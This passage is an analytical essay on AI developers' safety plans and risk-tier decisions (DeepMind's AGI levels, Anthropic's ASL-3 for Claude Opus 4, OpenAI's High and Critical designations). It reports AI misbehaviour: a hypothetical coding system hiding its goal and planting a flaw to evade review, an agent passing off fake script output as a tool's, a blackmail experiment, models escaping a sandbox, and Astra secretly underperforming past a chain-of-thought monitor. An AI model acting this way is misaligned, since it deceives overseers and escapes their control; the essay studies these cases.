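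The plan depends less on level 4 than its prominence suggests. Different harms require different capabilities, so Shah and colleagues don't think the risks begin at any single level, though they find it useful to imagine one "for illustrative purposes". Choosing a level also gives them something definite to forecast. By "short timelines" they mean Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade.

### Five assumptions about how AGI will arrive

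Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep using current methods, which combine learning and search with ever more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The research group Epoch AI studied what might stop this growth before 2030, including shortages of electricity, chips and data, and concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was feasible. A rival method would also have to compete with an industry that has already bought chips and trained staff for the current methods.

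In *45*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to this part of the plan, what would make the assumption false. Albanie said that AI made by copying human brains would, but that replacing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would not. The assumption is therefore loose enough to accept easily, but Filan pointed out that a looser assumption justifies fewer specific research choices. If current methods stall, the plan becomes less relevant, but the danger does too. Shah and colleagues accept that if something quite different replaces current methods, they would have to rethink their approach from the start.

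Shah and colleagues also assume that progress won't stop at human ability. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected score of almost 99 per cent against a player with that record rating. AI systems have also become more general, so they expect AI to outperform humans on more and more tasks. They looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best humans and didn't find one. Because of this assumption, the plan uses AI to help supervise AI.

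Timing is the most uncertain part. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In a 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Shah and colleagues considered it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on "anytime" safeguards, which developers could add to existing training methods at short notice. As a result, slower research, which might give stronger guarantees, gets less attention.

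Progress could also speed up once AI systems do the research. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to show when this would happen. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the amount of research effort. Then

*growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β.*

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, *β* how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and *θ* is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*, then effort rises with efficiency (*I = c × A*), and the equation becomes

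*growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).*

Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. With *β* set at 1 for illustration, a *λ* of 1.2 would raise the growth rate by about 15 per cent each time efficiency doubled, while a *λ* of 0.83 would lower it by about 11 per cent. The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio *λ ÷ β* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate suggests a slowdown but doesn't rule out acceleration. In other fields the typical estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

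The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimate upward, and holds the stock of computers fixed, which biases the estimate downward. Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

### Continuity and the problem of speed

The fifth assumption, approximate continuity, is that general ability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. It is the main justification for planning for one level at a time. If it is true, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next one arrives. If AI could go in a single step from a chatbot to a system that replaced all human workers, developers would have to prepare for every level at once.

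The evidence for continuity is fairly good. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and researchers can predict average scores on broad AI tests to within about 20 percentage points when computing power rises tenfold. Scores on a single task are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step, such as GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, and that step involved an increase in computing power of about tenfold or more. They argue that a jump in one narrow skill is less dangerous because a complex attack needs many skills.

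They acknowledge a gap in this argument. People outside the company may find a new way to get more out of a model after its release, for example by connecting it to better tools. Users would then suddenly have abilities that had never gone through safety testing.

Progress can be continuous relative to research effort and still be extremely fast in calendar time if AI systems multiply the amount of research. Filan asked how people could keep testing and repairing safeguards in that case. If new safeguards were due every three days, and then every day and a half, even Google DeepMind's staff would eventually be too slow, and AI systems would have to do much of the safety research.

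Albanie agreed that in a fast scenario this was "a fairly foundational component" of the approach. He said progress would have to stop if the company could not become confident enough in such a scheme. He did not say who would order the stop or what evidence would be enough. That matters because, in the situation he described, the people in charge have little time and strong reasons to continue.

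### Four kinds of risk and the return to thresholds

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of response they need, so their categories cut across domains such as biology and cybersecurity.

| Risk | What happens | Example | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Main focus |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives answers that it knows are wrong but that reviewers will accept | Main focus |
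| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | It overloads a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | People gradually lose control as they hand more decisions to AI | Left mostly to governance |

These areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

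For misuse, the plan soon returns to domain thresholds. The Frontier Safety Framework puts this part into practice through its critical capability levels. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's public summary, mentions both the Levels of AGI and these capability thresholds, but only the thresholds determine when a model needs extra protection, so nobody has to decide whether the model has reached level 4.

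The general level matters more for misalignment. Shah and colleagues are most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal of its own and hides that goal because it knows its developers would object. In one of their examples, developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes go into use. The system learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. Once its developers trust it and check it less, it plants a flaw that lets it deploy code without review.

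A system needs good planning skills to do this, and Shah and colleagues think more capable models will very likely have them. They also think flawed rewards are common and hard to avoid. They are least sure that a system would turn such rewards into a harmful long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. As of April 2025, they had not seen this happen.

The developers' first defence is to train the model to have the right goals. Since human reviewers can't always tell whether a very capable system's answer is good, the plan relies on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. The developers then train the model on a wide range of cases, especially those where it is likely to fail.

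The second defence assumes that the first has failed. Developers limit the model's access to tools and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a spy. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

Even here, the safety argument Google DeepMind needs depends on a model's ability to do harm, not on its general level. Testers can examine that ability without rating the model on most cognitive tasks. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, but Shah and colleagues thought this argument might soon stop working. Once it does, the developer has to show that its monitoring would catch and stop the model. The Framework of early 2025 already had thresholds for this risk, based on a model's ability to undermine human control.

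### Does planning by a level work?

Naming a level is useful because researchers then know what their safeguards have to withstand. Anyone who proposes human review as a safeguard has to explain how it would work when the system is better than 99 per cent of skilled people. They could avoid that question if the plan only promised to prepare for "advanced AI". The level also keeps the problem manageable, since Shah and colleagues think people with AI assistance may be able to oversee a system moderately more capable than themselves, even if they couldn't oversee a superintelligence.

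But a dangerous ability may arrive well before level 4, since an attacker needs a model to be good at only a few tasks. Shah and colleagues handle this well by testing for dangerous abilities separately and not making misuse safeguards wait for a general level. As a result, level 4 has little effect on the misuse half of their plan.

Their answer to the lack of an agreed test for the level is weaker. The percentiles count only people with the relevant skill, so someone has to decide who has it. Albanie told Filan that for juggling he might count those who can juggle three balls, and conceded that the definition is not completely self-contained. If another tester counted only people who can juggle five, the same robot could drop from Exceptional to Competent.

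This uncertainty is tolerable for safeguards that already exist, because developers can add them at any time. It is a bigger problem for the risks that Shah and colleagues have postponed. They expect to notice these risks in time by tracking the relevant abilities, and they rely on continuity for warning. If progress accelerates sharply, the warning might last only days, and without a test the company might not know that its systems had advanced beyond those it had planned for.

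Filan also noted that refusals, filters and monitoring all require developers to know which requests are dangerous. A very capable system might discover a new kind of weapon, and some users might learn of it before the developer had updated its safeguards. Albanie agreed that the company would have to keep looking for new threats. Filan suggested that the developer could use its own model to search for them first, which would help only if the developer kept the model to itself for long enough. If the model's weights were already public, nobody could withdraw access.

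Shah and colleagues also admit that no developer can solve the misuse problem alone. If one company protects its model well and another doesn't, an attacker can use the second company's model. They consider governance at least as important as the technical work, though their plan doesn't cover it.

### OpenAI's automated alignment researcher

OpenAI had earlier built a plan around a different level of ability. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out how to control superintelligence within four years. The team first wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person. OpenAI would then run it with vast amounts of computing power to find ways to align more capable systems.

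The human-level part referred only to alignment research, so a system could qualify by being good at that job while failing at many of the tasks that count toward AGI. OpenAI aimed the whole project at superintelligence because it was unsure how fast AI would progress and wanted to prepare for the harder case. Google DeepMind's researchers left superintelligence for later and treated automation as a way to speed up safety research, not as its main goal.

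Each approach has a weakness where the other is stronger. OpenAI's plan dealt directly with the most powerful systems but depended on trusting the first automated researcher. The team planned to check whether it was trustworthy by searching automatically for bad behaviour and by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that such plans are appealing because AI research is a narrower task than everything an AGI would do, but argues that an "AI scientist" won't solve the safety problem.

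Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned automated researcher could sabotage the work of aligning its successor, and that people might struggle to detect this because they would be checking research nobody had done before. Monitoring might stop the system from causing a disaster without making it try hard to produce a safe successor. Their own plan has the same weakness if AI progresses quickly, because it would then also depend on automated safety research.

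OpenAI's team never got far enough to test the idea. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company disbanded the team, which still had about 25 people, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI had announced the team less than a year earlier and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to that amount. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or something else.

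After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying they would put more emphasis on testing models under development. The episode shows how easily a long-term safety plan can fail when its budget depends on leaders who are also trying to release products. It provides little evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher could work.

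OpenAI now has the broader goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it restated in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Such a system could make models more capable as well as safer. In 2025, Shah and colleagues expected AI to speed up capability and safety research at roughly similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They could not predict whether this would last. They wrote that developers might have to invest more in using AI for safety if it turned out to help capability research much more.

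## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: safeguards switched on as a precaution

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put a model in a higher risk tier without having shown that it had crossed the tier's threshold. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used for a released model. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry. Both companies were mainly worried that their model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, but neither had firm evidence that it would help much.

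### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic made part of the decision before it had any results for Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on proxy tests for weapons work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company then decided to apply the safeguards to its next frontier model, whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted to have them ready early and to start finding their faults.

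Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants could also use versions of Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Sonnet 4 is a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time as Opus 4. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

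The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the people with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, an increase that Anthropic put at 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right for such a small trial. Both averages had a margin of 13 points either way, so at the extremes the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

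The other biology tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a weapons plan | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1, five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
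| Designing DNA fragments that work and get past screening | Success for at least one pathogen | None | None |

Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the two lines on the other. It did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and reported substantially more risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors in its answers that would have stopped many attackers.

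Anthropic concluded that it couldn't clearly rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, partly because an expert who probed the model for help with new kinds of weapon found it about as capable as its predecessor. Sonnet 4 stayed under the older ASL-2 protections.

The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, under a standard it had revised a week earlier. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed. The company expected to block some legitimate questions by mistake and to spend moderately more on computing. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

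### What OpenAI tested

ChatGPT agent could research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's threshold for High.

On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, the agent did about as well as o3, the company's earlier reasoning model, or slightly better. It got the highest score on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell below the 42 per cent median for scientists with doctorates. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than earlier models. Even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score on that test, so the test is little help in judging when a model becomes dangerous.

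Outside specialists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer difference. They gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The specialists also found the agent more accurate at identifying ways to do the most harm with the least effort. But when it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

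OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that wouldn't refuse them. They rated its answers close to a specialist's, but it performed worse on tasks that required it to act. They thought graduate students with laboratory experience would gain the most. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

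OpenAI justified the designation by the sum of recent improvements. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and several small gains could together take a model past the threshold. This approach is sensible because a company that compares each model only with the one before it, and waits for a single large jump, may miss a threshold crossed in small steps.

It also makes the designation harder to interpret. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* says that the agent performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had released without a High designation. The tier therefore changed much more than the measured ability did. The post also notes that, for the first time, OpenAI's argument for a system's safety depended on its safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities.

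Those safeguards covered all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether an answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content. It was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted users in fields such as biodefence.

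OpenAI used almost identical precautionary wording in August for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Its evidence still did not include a trial that measured how much a model helped people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers published that July, credits only Anthropic with such a trial.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Neither company published a formula for its decision, but a simple rule from decision theory fits what they did. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *H* the harm of missing safeguards that turn out to be necessary. Adding safeguards has an expected loss of *(1 − p) × C*, and leaving them off has an expected loss of *p × H*. The company should add them when

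*p > C ÷ (C + H).*

If *H* is 19 times *C*, the cut-off is 5 per cent. At that cut-off, a company that is 90 per cent sure its model is below the threshold should still add the safeguards, because there is a 10 per cent chance that it is not.

*H* should be less than the damage of a pandemic, because most models that cross the threshold will never lead to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving such a model unprotected raises the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. Then *H* is $500 million, and the 5 per cent cut-off applies if needless safeguards cost about $26 million. Safeguards are also imperfect, and if they prevent only half the harm, the cut-off rises to about 9.5 per cent.

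The rule favours early action when safeguards impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Anthropic had already done much of the work by May 2025, and it could switch the classifiers off again, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting on the same principle. If the required response is to stop development, *C* could be as large as *H*, and the company should then act only when it thinks the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold. This helps explain why Anthropic found precaution much harder to promise at higher levels.

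The weak point is *p*, because none of the tests measures it. Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift in its trials translated to the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill mattered compared with theory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) started from the Opus 4 decision and asked whether such tests capture the danger at all.

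### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on that question came nine months after the first designation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein.

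The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Opus 4 and o3, with safety classifiers off. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

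Too few people finished for the main comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. Using this model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

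The gain may have been modest partly because the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help from the models.

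The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It also supports Anthropic's warning that written plans are a poor substitute for laboratory work. The 2.53 in Anthropic's trial measures the quality of a plan, while the 1.42 here measures the chance of completing a task, but a lower figure here is what one would expect if some of the difficulty lies in the hands-on work.

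The study can't establish whether Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold. That threshold is "significant" help, which has no agreed number, and the study's interval runs from a slight hindrance to more than double the success rate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. A determined attacker might also persist for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The evidence is even less direct for OpenAI's designation, because ChatGPT agent isn't among the models they list.

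The result should lower anyone's estimate of *p* for Opus 4, but probably not below a cut-off as low as 5 per cent. It also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to act in May 2025, before the trial had started.

### How far the models were from AGI

By general measures, both models were a long way from AGI. METR estimated that Opus 4 had a time horizon of about 101 minutes, meaning it could complete half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people about that long. The fuller description of OpenAI's Agents stage calls for several days of work. Four Anthropic researchers each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could fully replace a junior colleague.

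ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize team introduced in March 2025, showed a different gap. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. Every puzzle is unique, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), so a model can't memorise the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one. The best AI scores before Opus 4's release were in the low single digits.

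These figures are now out of date. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, which limited computing resources, scored 24.03 per cent, and models have advanced a great deal since. The older figures still show that a company could have good reason to apply a risk tier to a model that struggled with puzzles most people can do.

A general scale would probably put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same level, yet only Opus 4 got ASL-3 safeguards, because it was clearly stronger at a few biological tasks. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard software problems and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, and each solved 22 of 39 public cybersecurity challenges. Sonnet 4 did better on some AI research tasks. ChatGPT agent likewise showed no improvement over o3 in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity and AI research.

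The two kinds of scale can be compared directly for GPT-5. In 2025 it was at High in biology on OpenAI's risk scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at 57 out of 100 on their ten-part definition of AGI.

### How much the news should have changed anyone's mind

A designation can still be weak evidence about AGI, because a model with strong general abilities is more likely to be good at biology too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how weak. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that before the announcement someone gives a 10 per cent chance that AGI is near, say within three years. They think a developer would make such a designation with 90 per cent probability if AGI is near and 60 per cent if it isn't. After the announcement, their estimate should be

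*(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14 per cent.*

The estimate rises by only about 4 points because the designation was fairly likely whether or not AGI was near. A developer that acts on a small probability of danger will make many designations even when AGI is far off. The same news would raise the estimate to 50 per cent if the chance of a designation when AGI is not near were 10 per cent instead of 60. That lower figure would make sense only if developers waited for proof and the threshold required broad ability.

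The second designation should have changed the estimate even less. If the two designations were independent, applying the formula again would give 20 per cent. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar worries, consulted some of the same specialists and were both acting out of caution, so ChatGPT agent's designation added little to the evidence from Claude Opus 4's in May. Someone who had already read the test results would learn almost nothing about AGI from the designation.

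Some press coverage treated the label as a judgment on AI in general. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) called the ASL-3 decision a sign of "just how powerful and potentially dangerous" AI had become, although it also reported that Anthropic couldn't rule the danger out. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* wrongly presented the safeguards as a response to an experiment in which Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. That experiment was part of a separate assessment of the model's behaviour, and the ASL-3 decision was about weapons.

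Fortune (2025) correctly reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, but wrote that this meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That ability defines the High threshold, and OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met it. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), made the risk sound established, but the article's first sentence said only that the model "might" raise it.

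Other reporters conveyed the uncertainty. In TIME, Perrigo (2025) wrote that the newest models "might be capable" of helping terrorists and described the launch of Opus 4 as the first real test of Anthropic's policy. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* said that Opus 4 had not yet shown a need for the ASL-3 safeguards. It also called ASL-3 the company's highest-tier protocol, though it was the highest only among the safeguards then in use. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described the measures as a way to limit "potential misuse" of Opus 4.

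## GPT-6 Astra: "Critical" and "AGI" in the same week

OpenAI first designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity as a precaution, just as it had designated ChatGPT agent as High a year earlier. On September 1, 2026, it announced that it had found Astra to be Critical. Two days later it released the model, and Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." The press often reported both claims in the same story.

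### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring.

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in Astra's coding and cybersecurity skills. OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would test the model with government agencies and outside safety organizations.

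OpenAI continued smaller training runs under tighter controls but held back larger ones for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on August 28, four days before the designation. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also said the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI made both judgments at once and so avoided the halt in development that the Preparedness Framework requires for a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The August precaution served much the same purpose as that rule, but it stopped only the work that did not meet the new security requirements.

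### The two conditions and the evidence

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. A hardened system has extra defences against attack, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The second condition is that, given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

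A model could meet the first condition by finding flaws and writing exploits without planning a whole attack. OpenAI does not appear to have stated which condition Astra met, but its summary of the finding is closest to the first. OpenAI wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in browser software. OpenAI warned that the score might be too high because Astra had probably seen some old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test.

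The most direct evidence came from tests on two hardened products, a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts watched for safety problems but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break the browser, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the public release. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names and methods.

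Results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, are harder to reconcile with the designation. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened" than OpenAI did. Even so, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many", so outsiders can't confirm from the published evidence that Astra fully met the first condition. The designation rests partly on OpenAI's judgment, which seems reasonable given that Astra broke into two well-defended products in less than two days each.

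### What the designation changed

Most of the new protections date from August, when Critical was only a possibility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and monitoring of everything the model does during internal work, including its chain of thought. A new version must also pass alignment tests before employees can use it.

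OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. If the monitor finds signs of serious misbehaviour, such as moving private data without permission, it can pause or end the task. It runs alongside the model rather than checking each action in advance, so some harm could happen before it intervenes.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate failures but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming on a test.

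This happened under instruction, and Astra generally behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody told it to cheat. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security problems and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the target in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. The earlier finding makes this result less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

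The designation also affected who could use Astra's cyber skills. OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its program for cybersecurity defenders, and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers a version that refuses advanced cyber work. In a test, this standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92 per cent for Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders. OpenAI expected the standard safeguards to block some legitimate security work.

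The Fortune article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release by an unspecified period, so it is unclear how much time all this added.

### What Brockman said about AGI

Brockman's claim about AGI varied in strength across news reports. Axios reported his view that people might one day trace AGI's arrival to "about this model". Forlini quoted him saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also told reporters, "I think we're there," but only after leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

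Brockman based his argument mainly on Astra's computer use, its ability to work with spreadsheets, forms and websites as a person does. He thought AGI had arrived gradually. Computer use matters because so much office work happens on a screen, but a system that can operate the tools of many professions isn't necessarily better than people at the work. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Brockman offered no measurement of that.

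Independent results on professional work were mixed. Astra beat its predecessor on long office-style projects but did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, according to tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### Two scores on one test

Brockman also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning it had become too easy to measure further progress. The test is a set of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports results for two harnesses (software that manages a model's memory and tools).

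The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
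| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. This suggests that many of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track of earlier work, not from being unable to understand the games.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness understates its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reported large gains for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features. The argument has some merit, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI's customers can use these features too.

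But models should be compared under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. On that harness, Astra's 62.7 per cent was a very large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent and the about 30 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Astra may not be the only model that can score close to 100 per cent with a harness. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the harness Strands makes. If the claim is accurate, anyone who treats Astra's 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI should say the same of Opus 5, even though it failed most of the test under standard conditions.

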